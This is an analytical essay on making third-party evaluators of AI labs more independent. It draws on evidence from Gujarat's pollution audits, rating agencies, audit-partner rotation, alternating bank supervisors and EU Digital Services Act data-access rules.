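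The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, and they were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. The Board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. So the reform reduced pollution because a regulator was ready to act on what auditors reported. A more honest report about an AI model would do less to change a lab's behavior if nobody with power over the lab had to respond to it.

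### Which part of the package worked

The Gujarat trial is the best evidence that changing an auditor's incentives can make its reports more honest. It is weaker evidence for pooled funding, because every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some would work alone. If a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could keep shopping for lenient ones. A plant could also bribe an auditor chosen by lottery if nobody checked the auditor's work. And an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling may invent readings, no matter who assigned the auditor.

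The results give some evidence about the separate parts of the new rules. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules drifted down during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. That suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, although something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks improved accuracy. Towards the end of the trial, the colleges began checking some plants under the old rules. Audit firms whose clients had recently been checked then reported more accurately on plants under the old rules, even though those plants still chose and paid them.

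The central fund in the trial also differed from what people usually propose for AI because the researchers raised the money, so no plant could threaten to stop contributing. If labs paid into a fund, a large contributor might be able to make that threat.

Back-checks would be harder to copy in AI evaluation. An engineering college can put a probe in the same chimney ten days later and get a comparable number. A second team could repeat a random fifth of an evaluator's tests on the same version of a model, which would catch invented or careless scores. A repeat would be much less useful for a judgement such as METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the speedup at Anthropic, because two honest teams could disagree about it. Paying evaluators for accuracy has the same problem, because it requires a true answer to compare the report with.

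The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits, but those figures rest on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

### What Gujarat kept

Gujarat's regulator approved the reforms in 2012 but needed the court's permission and didn't introduce them until 2015. Its software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay them a fixed price. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that the new guidelines also required someone to double-check auditors' work. But on-site checks had not begun by 2019, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which supported the trial. Officials were reviewing the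 reports themselves, and a former official told 3ie that only the "practicable" suggestions had gone ahead. The trial can't show whether random assignment and fixed fees keep auditors honest without the checks.

Pollution regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied versions of the scheme and changed nothing; neither had a system of outside auditors to reform. In 2025 India's national government issued its own audit rules, which assign auditors at random and bar them from auditing projects in which they have financial, professional or family ties, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. The rules do not settle who should pay, and they leave fees to any guidelines the government may issue later, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution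 authorities* (2025). Random assignment has so far spread further in India than central payment, perhaps because it needs little more than software.

### When bond issuers began to pay

Rating agencies once earned their money by selling ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For four years, bond issuers paid Moody's but not S&P, and many bonds had ratings from both.

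In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds to isolate the effect of who pays. When only Moody's charged issuers, S&P rated the bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A real improvement in the bonds' quality should have raised both agencies' ratings, so the comparison largely rules out changes in quality as the explanation.

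The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to S&P moving one bond in five up by a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably earned it higher fees or had lower credit quality. The agency has most to gain from a generous rating in the first case, and the issuer in the second.

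The main weakness in this inference is that the higher ratings may have been more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same change in payment and finds that when issuer-paid agencies gave the more optimistic ratings, companies went on to earn higher profits. Those agencies also became better than investor-paid ones at predicting defaults. A company may share more private information with an agency it has hired, so S&P may have raised its ratings because it learned good news.

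Both explanations could be partly right. The pattern across bonds doesn't settle the question, because an agency might also work harder and learn more when the fee is higher. The evidence also comes from a single switch, which S&P made during a recession, so some of the change could have come from the two agencies reacting differently to the economy rather than from fees.

AI evaluators also get much of their information from the companies they examine, so a fund that ended direct payment could make labs less forthcoming. METR has received confidential information from several labs without taking their money, which suggests that this problem is manageable. A pooled fund would still be safer if it came with separate guarantees of access.

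### When the customer also chooses

Brands that buy clothes or electronics from factories abroad often require an outside audit of working conditions, which either the brand or the factory pays for. Short, Toffel and Hugill studied nearly 17,000 such audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016) and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid.

Factories were not randomly assigned to pay for their audits, and nobody re-inspected them to count the violations an auditor had missed. A well-run factory might pay for its own audit to attract new customers, and would have fewer violations to report. Adjusting for a factory's country and industry can't fully remove this problem. The study is useful mainly because it found an effect in the same direction as the Gujarat trial, in a very different industry and with a much larger sample.

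Car emissions tests in New York State, where drivers choose the garage, provide evidence about how customer choice affects inspections. The state restricts what garages can charge, so they can't compete much on price. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel analysed 28 million tests from more than 11,000 garages in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Garages with more competitors passed more of their customers' cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

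Garages in crowded areas may get different cars and drivers, and no independent retest showed which passes were false. But if the explanation is right, regulating fees can make leniency more important, because garages have few other ways to compete. The same could happen with an AI fund that paid every evaluator a standard rate and let labs choose among them, because evaluators would still have a reason to be agreeable.

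Bond issuers also take advantage of being able to choose their rating agencies. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* estimates how generous each agency tends to be towards each company, and finds that new bonds are more likely to carry ratings from the agencies that favour their issuer. The pattern is strongest when a bond has only one rating. Issuers often delay less favourable ratings until after they have sold the bond, as the ratings-shopping model predicts.

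Bonds with inflated ratings later had more downgrades and defaults, but investors had partly protected themselves by demanding higher interest. They could do this because agencies rate thousands of bonds and investors can later see which ones default. Readers of a system card have no comparable record to tell them whether one evaluator is usually more lenient with OpenAI than another.

### Why nobody assigns rating agencies

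Many complex mortgage securities had received top ratings shortly before they collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. In May 2010, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment from Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker that would have stopped issuers of such securities from choosing the agency that rated them first. A board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would have picked the agency instead. Issuers would still have paid for their own ratings rather than contributing to a pooled fund.

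House and Senate negotiators replaced the board with a study in the final Dodd-Frank Act. After the study, the SEC had to adopt the Senate's system or a better alternative, but only as far as it thought a rule "necessary or appropriate". The SEC published the study in December 2012 without endorsing any system, and held a public discussion in May 2013. In 2014 it tightened its rules on rating agencies' internal controls and disclosures but still let issuers choose their agency.

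Opponents reasonably objected that investors might treat an assigned rating as government-approved, when the Act also aimed to reduce reliance on ratings. They also objected that an agency guaranteed work might have little reason to do it well. Under the Senate's plan, the board would review agencies' performance to address this, but it can take years to learn whether a rating was accurate. The largest agencies also had a financial reason to oppose the plan, since it threatened a profitable business.

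Nobody tried assignment, so this episode does not show that it would have failed. It is better evidence of why reforms are not adopted. Congress gave the SEC a difficult design problem and no firm obligation to solve it, and several well-funded groups preferred the existing system. In Gujarat, by contrast, even the plants and auditors agreed that the old system was useless, and the regulator had helped to design the trial. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no third-party audit market in which someone other than the audited party hired the auditor.

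A lottery worked well in Gujarat because the Board had dozens of audit firms that could all take the same measurements. Only a few organisations can examine a frontier model, and they specialise, so a pure lottery might send biosecurity experts to look for scheming. The assigning body could instead list the evaluators that are qualified to answer a particular question and have no serious conflict of interest, then draw one at random. Even if only one qualifies, the lab loses its power to reject an evaluator it dislikes.

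An assigned evaluator would also need time to learn a lab's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when getting to know the client is expensive. A longer assignment would suit embedded work, but it would also give the evaluator more time to grow close to the lab.

### Pooled money in practice

The Health Effects Institute, a nonprofit, is one of the longest-running examples of a regulator and an industry jointly funding research that neither controls. The US Environmental Protection Agency and carmakers set it up in 1980 to study the health effects of vehicle emissions, and each has provided about half of its core funding for most of its history. One committee of outside scientists chooses the research, a separate one reviews the results, and the institute publishes the results whether or not its funders like them.

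The institute's hardest test began in 1997, when the EPA set new limits on fine particles. The agency had relied on two large studies that linked these particles to early death, and industry groups demanded the underlying data. The institute appointed a team to reanalyse both studies, and in 2000 the team broadly confirmed the link. Carmakers had therefore helped pay for a result that supported stricter regulation.

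A single case can't show how the institute's funding affects its work in general. The institute also has two advantages that a fund paid for by AI labs would lack. It usually studies a pollutant that comes from every company's engines, so its findings don't single out one carmaker. Its two main funders also want different things, so each has a reason to complain if the research seems to favour the other. If four labs were a fund's only funders, they might all prefer lenient evaluations. Government or charitable money would help mostly by adding a funder with different interests.

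The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, relies on a compulsory levy. Congress created the board in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Public companies above a certain size must pay the levy according to their market value, and the SEC approves both the levy and the board's budget. An auditor generally may not sign a clean opinion for a company that is behind on its payments, so refusing to pay is impractical.

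The levy pays for inspectors who review a sample of the auditors' work, while companies still choose and pay their own auditors. This resembles the back-checks in Gujarat more than the central fund. Labs could similarly keep paying for evaluations while a levy paid a second team to repeat some of them. This would cost less than using a levy to fund every evaluation, but labs would still be free to choose lenient evaluators.

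A levy protects an examiner better from one angry company than from politicians. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the audit regulator and given its duties to the SEC. The provision was dropped in the Senate.

### Proposals for AI evaluators

In July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund in Tech Policy Press. Frontier labs would pool money in the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting attempts to interfere with their work, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

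Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund. They put that spending at $19 billion to $100 billion for the top companies, so each would owe about $10 million to $50 million. The fund would grow with the industry. But some labs rent most of their computing power and have little capital spending, so a fair formula would have to count rent as well.

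The proposal is vaguer about why a lab would keep paying after a critical report. It calls for the Frontier Model Forum to recruit the founding members and provide the initial funding, which would be quick because the Forum already supports a smaller AI Safety Fund. But the Forum is the labs' industry body, and the AI Safety Fund makes research grants rather than assigning examiners to the companies that finance it.

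At least one lab accepts the case for pooled funding. Anthropic wrote that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation", and would have preferred pooled or government money to paying Accenture itself. Anthropic deserves credit for criticising an arrangement it was about to use, but the criticism did not commit it to paying into a fund whose evaluators it couldn't choose.

Money is probably not the main obstacle. Anthropic plans to spend roughly $200 million a year on evaluation capacity, twice the size of the fund in the following example.

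### A $100 million fund with one large payer

Suppose four labs pay a total of $100 million a year into a fund. Lab A pays $40 million and the other three pay $20 million each. The fund assigns evaluators and plans to spend $25 million examining each lab. Then its evaluators publish a report that Lab A hates.

If contributions are voluntary, Lab A can leave and take 40% of the fund's income with it. Suppose it also shuts out its evaluators. The fund loses $40 million but no longer spends $25 million examining Lab A, so its budget gap is $15 million. The budgets for the other three examinations each fall by a fifth, from $25 million to $20 million. But the team assigned to Lab A loses all of its work, so it has a strong reason to avoid provoking Lab A, even though Lab A never paid it directly.

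The fund could promise to keep paying the team for the rest of its term. With a reserve of $40 million, it could pay everyone as planned for a year after Lab A left. Asking the other labs to fill the gap would be riskier, because each would have to raise its payment from $20 million to $33.3 million to restore the $100 million, and one of them might leave too.

If the law makes contributions compulsory and sets Lab A's share by a formula, Lab A can't cut the fund's income by walking out. It may still have influence if payers help run the fund. If votes were proportional to payments, Lab A would hold 40% and need only one of the other three labs to reach 60%, which would let the two of them decide who gets the next assignment. The table compares these arrangements.

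| Arrangement | What Lab A can do after the report | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A pays its own evaluator | End the contract | The evaluator loses the whole fee |
| Voluntary fund, no reserve | Leave with $40 million | Its assigned team loses all its work, and the other examinations shrink by a fifth |
| Voluntary fund, $40 million reserve | Leave with $40 million | Nobody for a year, then the same cuts |
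| Compulsory levy, votes in proportion to payment | Outvote the others with one ally | Evaluators it dislikes may get no more assignments |
| Compulsory levy, no votes for labs | Lobby to change the law | Nobody unless the lobbying succeeds |

A voluntary fund protects evaluators best when no payer contributes much more than the rest, labs must give long notice before leaving, and the fund has savings. In this example, equal payments of $25 million would remove the $15 million gap, because if Lab A left, the fund's income and planned spending would fall by the same amount. Equal payments would not help the team that lost its access to Lab A.

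Even under the compulsory levy, Lab A controls its models and records. It could pay its $40 million every year and still refuse to give the assigned evaluators access to them.

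## Studies of rotating auditors and supervisors

Even with pooled funding and assignment, the same people could examine the same lab for ten years. Rotation limits how long they can do so. It can apply to individuals, for example if METR assigned a different staff member to evaluate Anthropic, or to organisations, for example if another evaluator replaced METR.

A new examiner has fewer friends at the company and no earlier judgement to defend. Suppose METR has twice called a lab's monitoring adequate and now has doubts. To report them, METR would have to admit a mistake, while a successor could just report what it found. But the successor would know less about the lab's systems and rely more on the lab's staff to explain them, so its first reports might be worse.

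Rotation alone was not enough in Gujarat, where plants bought false reports despite a three-year limit on audit firms. Most of the other evidence comes from financial auditing, where regulators have required some form of rotation for decades.

### Replacing the person

An audit partner is the senior accountant who leads a company's audit. From the 1970s, the US profession's own rules generally required partners to leave a client after seven years and stay away for two. After the Enron scandal, Congress cut the limit to five years, and the SEC lengthened the time away to five years.

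*Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) uses data from China on the corrections that auditors made to companies' draft accounts. Outsiders normally see only the final accounts, so they can't tell whether clean accounts came from a careful company or from an auditor who fixed the errors. Corrections were significantly more frequent in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first.

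The increase in corrections in a partner's last year can't come from a new partner's review, because the same partner was still in charge. Corrections may have increased because departing partners knew that a successor would soon read their files, or because they had less reason to protect the relationship with the client. The second explanation fits the earlier model of candour, in which an evaluator has least to lose in its final year.

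The effects were much weaker in US data. In *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017) used confidential records from the US audit regulator on 3,333 clients of six large audit firms between 2008 and 2014. The records covered 3,852 changes of partner, 62% of them at the five-year limit. On measures such as misstated accounts, fraud-risk scores and inspectors' findings, audit quality did not decline over a partner's term and hardly improved when a new partner took over.

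The one exception was that companies announced more corrections to previously published accounts in the two years after a change of partner, which suggests that some new partners found their predecessors' mistakes. The published version, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, again reports little benefit from a new partner's fresh look.

The small effects are less surprising given that, at the median, the lead partner worked only 4.5% of an audit's total hours. Most of the work could continue with the same team. Total hours were only about 2% higher in the first year of a partner's term than in the third, and fees were about 1% lower. At large clients, the new partner seems to have "shadowed" the old one before taking over. But *Costs of Mandatory Periodic Audit Partner Rotation* finds that an audit firm's long experience with a client doesn't fully replace what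 the departing partner knew.

Gipper and colleagues could not test what happens when partners stay for ten or twenty years, because the rules limit them to five. That limit may itself stop quality from falling.

They also found that audit firms replaced some partners early, for no reason visible in the data. In the year before these departures, inspectors were about 14 percentage points more likely than otherwise to find a severe problem. The firms may have been removing partners whose work was poor. An AI evaluator could also replace such staff before a fixed term ends, but only if somebody checks their work closely enough to notice that it is poor.

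A smaller US study found weak evidence of harm. Kuang, Li, Sherwood and Whited searched 1.3 million company filings and found 171 changes of partner that the five-year rule had definitely caused. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020), they found no benefit from a fresh look and some evidence that material misstatements were more common just after a change. They urged caution because the sample was small and misstatements are rare.

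China and the United States differ in ways that might explain the conflicting results. *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality* (Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu, 2014) studied 273 Chinese companies and found that audits improved in the three years after a partner left. The improvement was largest in provinces with weak legal institutions and many competing audit firms. It found no improvement where legal institutions were stronger or a few firms dominated the market. The US has strong courts and a few dominant audit firms, so if the same pattern holds there, rotation would bring little benefit.

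That comparison suggests that rotation could help in AI evaluation because evaluators face little legal liability for a careless report, but that it might not because very few organisations do the work.

Cooling-off periods matter too, because partners can come back. In another Chinese study, *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation*, Firth, Rui and Wu (2012) found that partners who returned to former clients tended to treat them more favourably, judging by how often the partners qualified their opinions. Partners may return mainly to clients they already get on with, so returning might not be the cause. Either way, the finding is a reason not to let an evaluator's staff member stop evaluating a lab for a few months and then resume the same job.

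### Replacing the firm

Changing the whole audit firm, rather than just the partner, removes the firm's interest in keeping the client, but it also loses much more knowledge. Gipper and colleagues studied 431 cases in which a US company switched audit firms. Their estimates imply that the new firm charged about 15% less in its first year and worked about 9% more hours than if there had been no switch. Inspectors were also about 14 percentage points more likely to find a problem with the audit. No rule had forced these companies to switch, and some may have done so because they were already in trouble, so the figures are only a rough guide to compulsory rotation.

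Italy provides a better test because it required listed companies to change audit firms for decades before the rest of the EU did. An audit firm could serve at most nine years, in three-year terms. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later. New audit firms offered a discount at first, but later raised their fees by more than enough to recover it. Cameran and colleagues concluded that the Italian evidence did not support compulsory rotation.

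Another Italian study complicates that conclusion. In *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (2014), Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta argued that an audit firm has a reason to please its client during its first two terms, because it wants to be reappointed, but not during its third and last. According to Zanella's *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation*, they found that audit quality tended to be lower in the first two terms than in the third.

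By its third term, an audit firm knows the company well and can no longer be reappointed, so it is hard to say which of these improved its work. If learning were the whole explanation, most of the improvement should come between the first term and the second. Quality was lower in both of those terms, which fits the reappointment explanation somewhat better. If that explanation is right, Italy's problem was partly that the terms were renewable, and a single long, non-renewable term might have worked better. OpenAI's short embedded pilots have the same weakness as Italy's renewable terms.

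The EU's 2014 audit reform generally limits an audit firm to ten years with a listed company, on top of the existing rotation of partners. Countries can allow up to 20 years if the company puts the job out to tender, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly. In *Auditor rotation*, the most recent review of the research, Cameran and Pettinicchio (2026) argue that forcing companies to change audit firms has had limited or negative effects on audit quality, and that changing partners may be a more balanced way to encourage independence. Pettinicchio (2020) points out in *Empirical evidence* that requiring both kinds of rotation might also discourage auditors from putting effort into learning about a client.

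The best evidence for changing audit firms comes from Singer and Zhang, who examined 3,465 companies. They found that misstatements lasted about 2% longer for each extra year the audit firm had been in place, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2018). Errors lasted about 18% longer after ten years with the same firm than after one year, with no further effect beyond ten years. If this is right, changing firms is most useful within the first decade, and the EU's limit takes effect only at the end of that period.

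### Why the United States dropped firm rotation

After Enron, Congress considered requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, but ordered a study instead. In 2003 the US General Accounting Office reported that rotation might not be the most efficient way to strengthen auditors' independence, and recommended waiting to see how well the other new rules worked. Nearly all the largest audit firms had told it that first-year costs would rise by more than 20%, though they were not neutral, because they had clients to lose. Gipper and colleagues' estimates imply a smaller increase of 9% in hours, but hours are only part of the cost.

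The US audit regulator reopened the question in 2011 by asking for comments on a possible limit. It received more than 600 letters, most of them opposed. In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid the regulator from requiring rotation. The bill never became law, but by early 2014 the regulator had stopped working on the idea.

Opponents of mandatory firm rotation had a financial interest, but they also had a reasonable case. The costs were fairly certain, and *The audit mandatory rotation rule* (Cameran, Negri and Pettinicchio, 2015) concluded that research had not shown that the benefits were larger. The US already rotated audit partners and inspected audit firms' work, so rotating firms had less left to fix. AI evaluation generally has neither partner rotation nor inspections.

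### Banks that alternated between two supervisors

In most studies of examiners, it is hard to tell whether a good result reflects a lenient examiner or a healthy company. A US bank supervision rule made this easier by having many state-chartered banks alternate between state and federal supervisors from the mid-1990s, usually every 12 or 18 months. The rule was meant to spare banks two examinations in the same year. Only banks with good ratings qualified, and most were small.

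Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used the rule to compare how the two kinds of supervisor rated the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Each examination produced a score from 1, the best, to 5. In simplified form, they estimated

rating = the bank's usual rating + effect of that quarter + c × federal + chance,

where "federal" is 1 if a federal supervisor led the examination and 0 if a state supervisor did. The first term removes lasting differences between banks, and the second removes events that affected all of them, such as a recession. A bank could always deteriorate between two examinations, but it had no reason to do so only when it was the federal supervisor's turn. So if c is above zero, federal supervisors were stricter with the same banks.

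Federal supervisors made 62% of the downgrades, while state supervisors made 55% of the upgrades. The gap was largest in the score for a bank's management, which depends most on the examiner's judgement. Banks reported more bad loans and held more capital after federal examinations.

Some banks also seem to have prepared for the stricter supervisor. Their reported expenses, profits and bad loans began to shift in the two quarters before a federal examination. An AI lab that knew when a stricter evaluator was due could tidy its records, or release its riskiest model during the lenient evaluator's turn. Both would be harder if evaluators took turns by model and the lab learned late which one was coming.

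CSBS (2012), the association of state bank supervisors, objected to an earlier version of the study. It argued that state and federal examinations should not be treated as separate, because the examiners share information and often work together. It also rejected the assumption that a harsher rating is the correct one, arguing that state supervisors may understand local conditions better.

The first objection probably doesn't explain the gap, since cooperation should make the two sets of ratings more alike. The second is stronger, because ratings alone can't show which supervisors were right. The later version of Agarwal and colleagues' paper offers some evidence on that question. Banks were more likely to end up in serious trouble if federal supervisors had been much stricter with them than state supervisors had. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap between ratings went with a 40%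 higher likelihood of such trouble. But supervisors might disagree most about banks that are already fragile, and the researchers acknowledge they can't establish that leniency caused the trouble.

The state supervisors were more lenient than the federal ones, even though they had the same legal access, applied the same rating system and knew that a federal examiner would follow them. The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* relates the difference to how much weight supervisors gave to the local economy and, to some extent, to their resources. It finds no support for the claim that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. A state official who closes a bank may have to answer to local people who lose their jobs or loans, while a federal official is further away. So the study is mainly evidence that it matters who an examiner answers to, an effect the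 researchers could see because state and federal examiners alternated.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested the effect of the schedule itself by comparing banks that moved from joint to alternating examinations with similar banks whose supervision had not changed. The banks that moved then received better ratings and held slightly less capital. The researchers interpret this as looser supervision, because the stricter supervisor was now present only half the time.

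Anthropic has arrangements with both METR and Accenture. If the two took turns evaluating its models and Accenture, with its Claude business, proved more lenient, Anthropic would face the stricter evaluator only half the time. Having both examine the same model would cost more but would show where they disagreed.

### Rotation with one, two or four evaluators

Financial auditing has enough large firms for most companies to find a replacement auditor, but only one or two organisations may be qualified in a specialism such as detecting scheming. Suppose there are four labs, and an evaluator may examine a lab for three years but must then stay away from it for the next three. The table shows the share of time each lab would have an evaluator.

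| Qualified evaluators | If each can examine one lab at a time | If each can examine two labs at a time |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3 years in every 12 | 3 years in every 6 |
| Two | 3 years in every 6 | Always |
| Four | Always | Always, with capacity to spare |

Under these rules, a single evaluator can cover each lab at most half the time, however large it grows. Without rotation, an evaluator big enough for four labs could examine all of them continuously, so in that case the rule would halve the scrutiny. Shortening the cooling-off period to one year would raise coverage to three years in four, if the evaluator could handle three labs at once. But the same organisation would then keep returning to the same labs, and no competitor would ever check its work.

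With two evaluators that can each handle two labs, rotation works if they swap labs every three years, but the arrangement is fragile. If one evaluator has a conflict of interest with a lab, perhaps because the lab owns shares in the evaluator, that lab goes without an evaluator for three years in every six. Each evaluator also knows who will review its work and whose work it will review next, so the two could agree, openly or tacitly, not to embarrass each other.

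Four evaluators with one lab each can be reassigned in nine ways that give every evaluator a new lab, so a random draw becomes possible. But they have no spare capacity, so if one closes, a lab is left without an evaluator.

New evaluators also need time to understand a lab's systems. If that takes six months, the four labs together lose two of every twelve years of evaluation. The old and new evaluators could overlap for those six months, as some audit partners do, but somebody would have to pay for two extra years of work. Labs could also reasonably object that every rotation reveals their secrets to another organisation.

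Rotating individuals is much easier. If METR replaced two of its six people at Anthropic each year, each person would stay for three years, and four people who already knew the systems would remain at each change. With a three-year cooling-off period, METR would need twelve qualified people to keep six at Anthropic at all times, but the other six could work at OpenAI during that period. Rotation would limit friendships with Anthropic's staff, but METR would still need access, and the same managers would still approve its reports.

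Moving to a different organisation doesn't end an evaluator's dependence on the industry. In the model of candour, the final year at a lab carried no risk, but the other three labs can also read the evaluator's report. Suppose the evaluator's next post, at another lab, is worth the same 4 units as future access in that example, and a harsh report creates a 5% chance that the other lab turns it away. With a 10% chance that outsiders discover a softened finding, the evaluator's credibility must again be worth more than 2 units (0.05 × 4 / 0.1) for candour to be the better choice, whereas the threshold for the final year was previously zero.

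Rotation therefore works better if labs can't choose their next evaluator. A body that assigns evaluators could move a harsh one from OpenAI to Google DeepMind even if Google DeepMind disliked that evaluator's last report.

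## Laws that give outsiders a right of access

A body that assigns evaluators can stop a lab from picking a lenient one, but the lab can still turn the evaluator away unless a law requires it to open its systems. Such laws are new, and the longest relevant record comes from social media. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes how Twitter and Meta closed the tools researchers relied on just as governments wanted more independent evidence. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal claim to some of the data platforms hold.

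### Two routes to a platform's data

The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data from these services, and a different party controls access in each case.

Article 40(12), in effect since 2023, covers publicly accessible platform data, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the company. According to European Commission guidance (2025), they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to protect the data and request only what they need to study "systemic risks", such as illegal content or threats to elections.

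Article 40(4) covers non-public data, such as internal records of which posts a platform removed. Applicants must also belong to a research organisation and commit to publishing their results free of charge. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides on applications. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. If the regulator approves an application, it sends the company a "reasoned request". The company has 15 days to ask for changes, but only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. If it asks for changes, it must propose an alternative. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the two sides can go to mediation, and researchers can lose access later if they break its terms.

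An evaluator would want the second route, because a public authority, rather than the company under study, decides on access. But that route did not fully open until October 2025.

### Slow approvals

Catalina Goanta, Anda Iamnitchi and their team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, to study paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two members of the team already had experience from a pilot on how Article 40 should work. *If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes the rejection, which came about 80 working days after they applied. The Irish regulator found that they had failed five of the seven conditions, including those on data security and on independence from commercial interests.

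Some of the failures were about paperwork. The researchers worked full-time at universities but could not prove it, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. They had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch law to apply, but the Dutch regulator's assessment was only a non-binding opinion. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and think strict safeguards are right for such sensitive data. They advise future applicants to involve their university's lawyers and security officers from the start. A small nonprofit evaluator would find it hard to match that support.

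Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), citing a conference talk by the researcher Katrin Weller, reports that none of them had succeeded by mid-September. Regulators ask applicants several rounds of questions before they consider approval, so the first successes may still be coming. But AI evaluators work on much shorter timescales. METR had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days, an eighth of the time Goanta and Iamnitchi waited for a refusal.

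Approval of applications for public data depends heavily on the company. X, formerly Twitter, rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters, according to a conference report on snurb.info. The applications may have differed in quality, but the Commission's investigation of X suggests that X's own conduct explains much of the gap.

### The fine against X

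In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the DSA. It attributed €40 million of the fine to X's failures to give researchers access to data. In *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, Marsh and Seiling (2026) examined a version of the decision that US lawmakers had released.

For the first five months after the rule took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three employees handled them part-time. X would ask an applicant for more information on one point and then reject the application on another. It turned away researchers outside the EU, although the law doesn't require applicants to be in the EU. Its terms also banned scraping (the automated collection of data from public pages), and the Commission found this ban directly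 contrary to Article 40(12).

X has since agreed to provide free access, process applications faster and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping. Under the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has six months from July 2026 to make the changes. The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. Even if X meets the deadline, researchers will have waited more than three years for access they were legally entitled to.

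X.AI Holdings, one of the companies the Commission fined, has asked an EU court to annul the decision. It argues, among other things, that the Commission read Article 40(12) too broadly, according to EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026).

Researchers have also gone to court. Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit in Berlin, first sued X for data about Germany's February 2025 election. A court granted an injunction but lifted it in May. It accepted that the group could rely on the DSA but found the case not urgent enough, according to heise online's *Data access for researchers*. The group sued again before Hungary's 2026 election and won. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that on 17 February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to provide public data without quotas until the end of June. A right that evaluators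 can enforce in court doesn't depend on a regulator's willingness to act. But a small organisation needs money and patience to use it, and in the first case the May ruling came after the election.

### What approved researchers receive

A company can comply with an access law and still supply poor data. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) describe testing this during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections. They set up artificial accounts on Instagram and TikTok, recorded everything the platforms showed those accounts, then requested the same posts through Meta's and TikTok's official research tools.

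Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49.35% of the posts the accounts had seen. Within weeks, between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts became unavailable, often because they had broken TikTok's rules. The rate was about twice as high for political content. TikTok's tool supplied only 32 of the 186 data fields that its website sends to a user's browser. The missing fields included signs of how the platform had labelled or demoted posts. Researchers who relied on the official tools would therefore learn more about how people used the platforms than about what the companies did.

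Bekavac and Palmieri could measure the gaps only because they had collected their own copy for comparison. An evaluator inside an AI lab has no such copy. If OpenAI gave an evaluator only half of the relevant training records, the evaluator could not tell from the public interface that the other half was missing.

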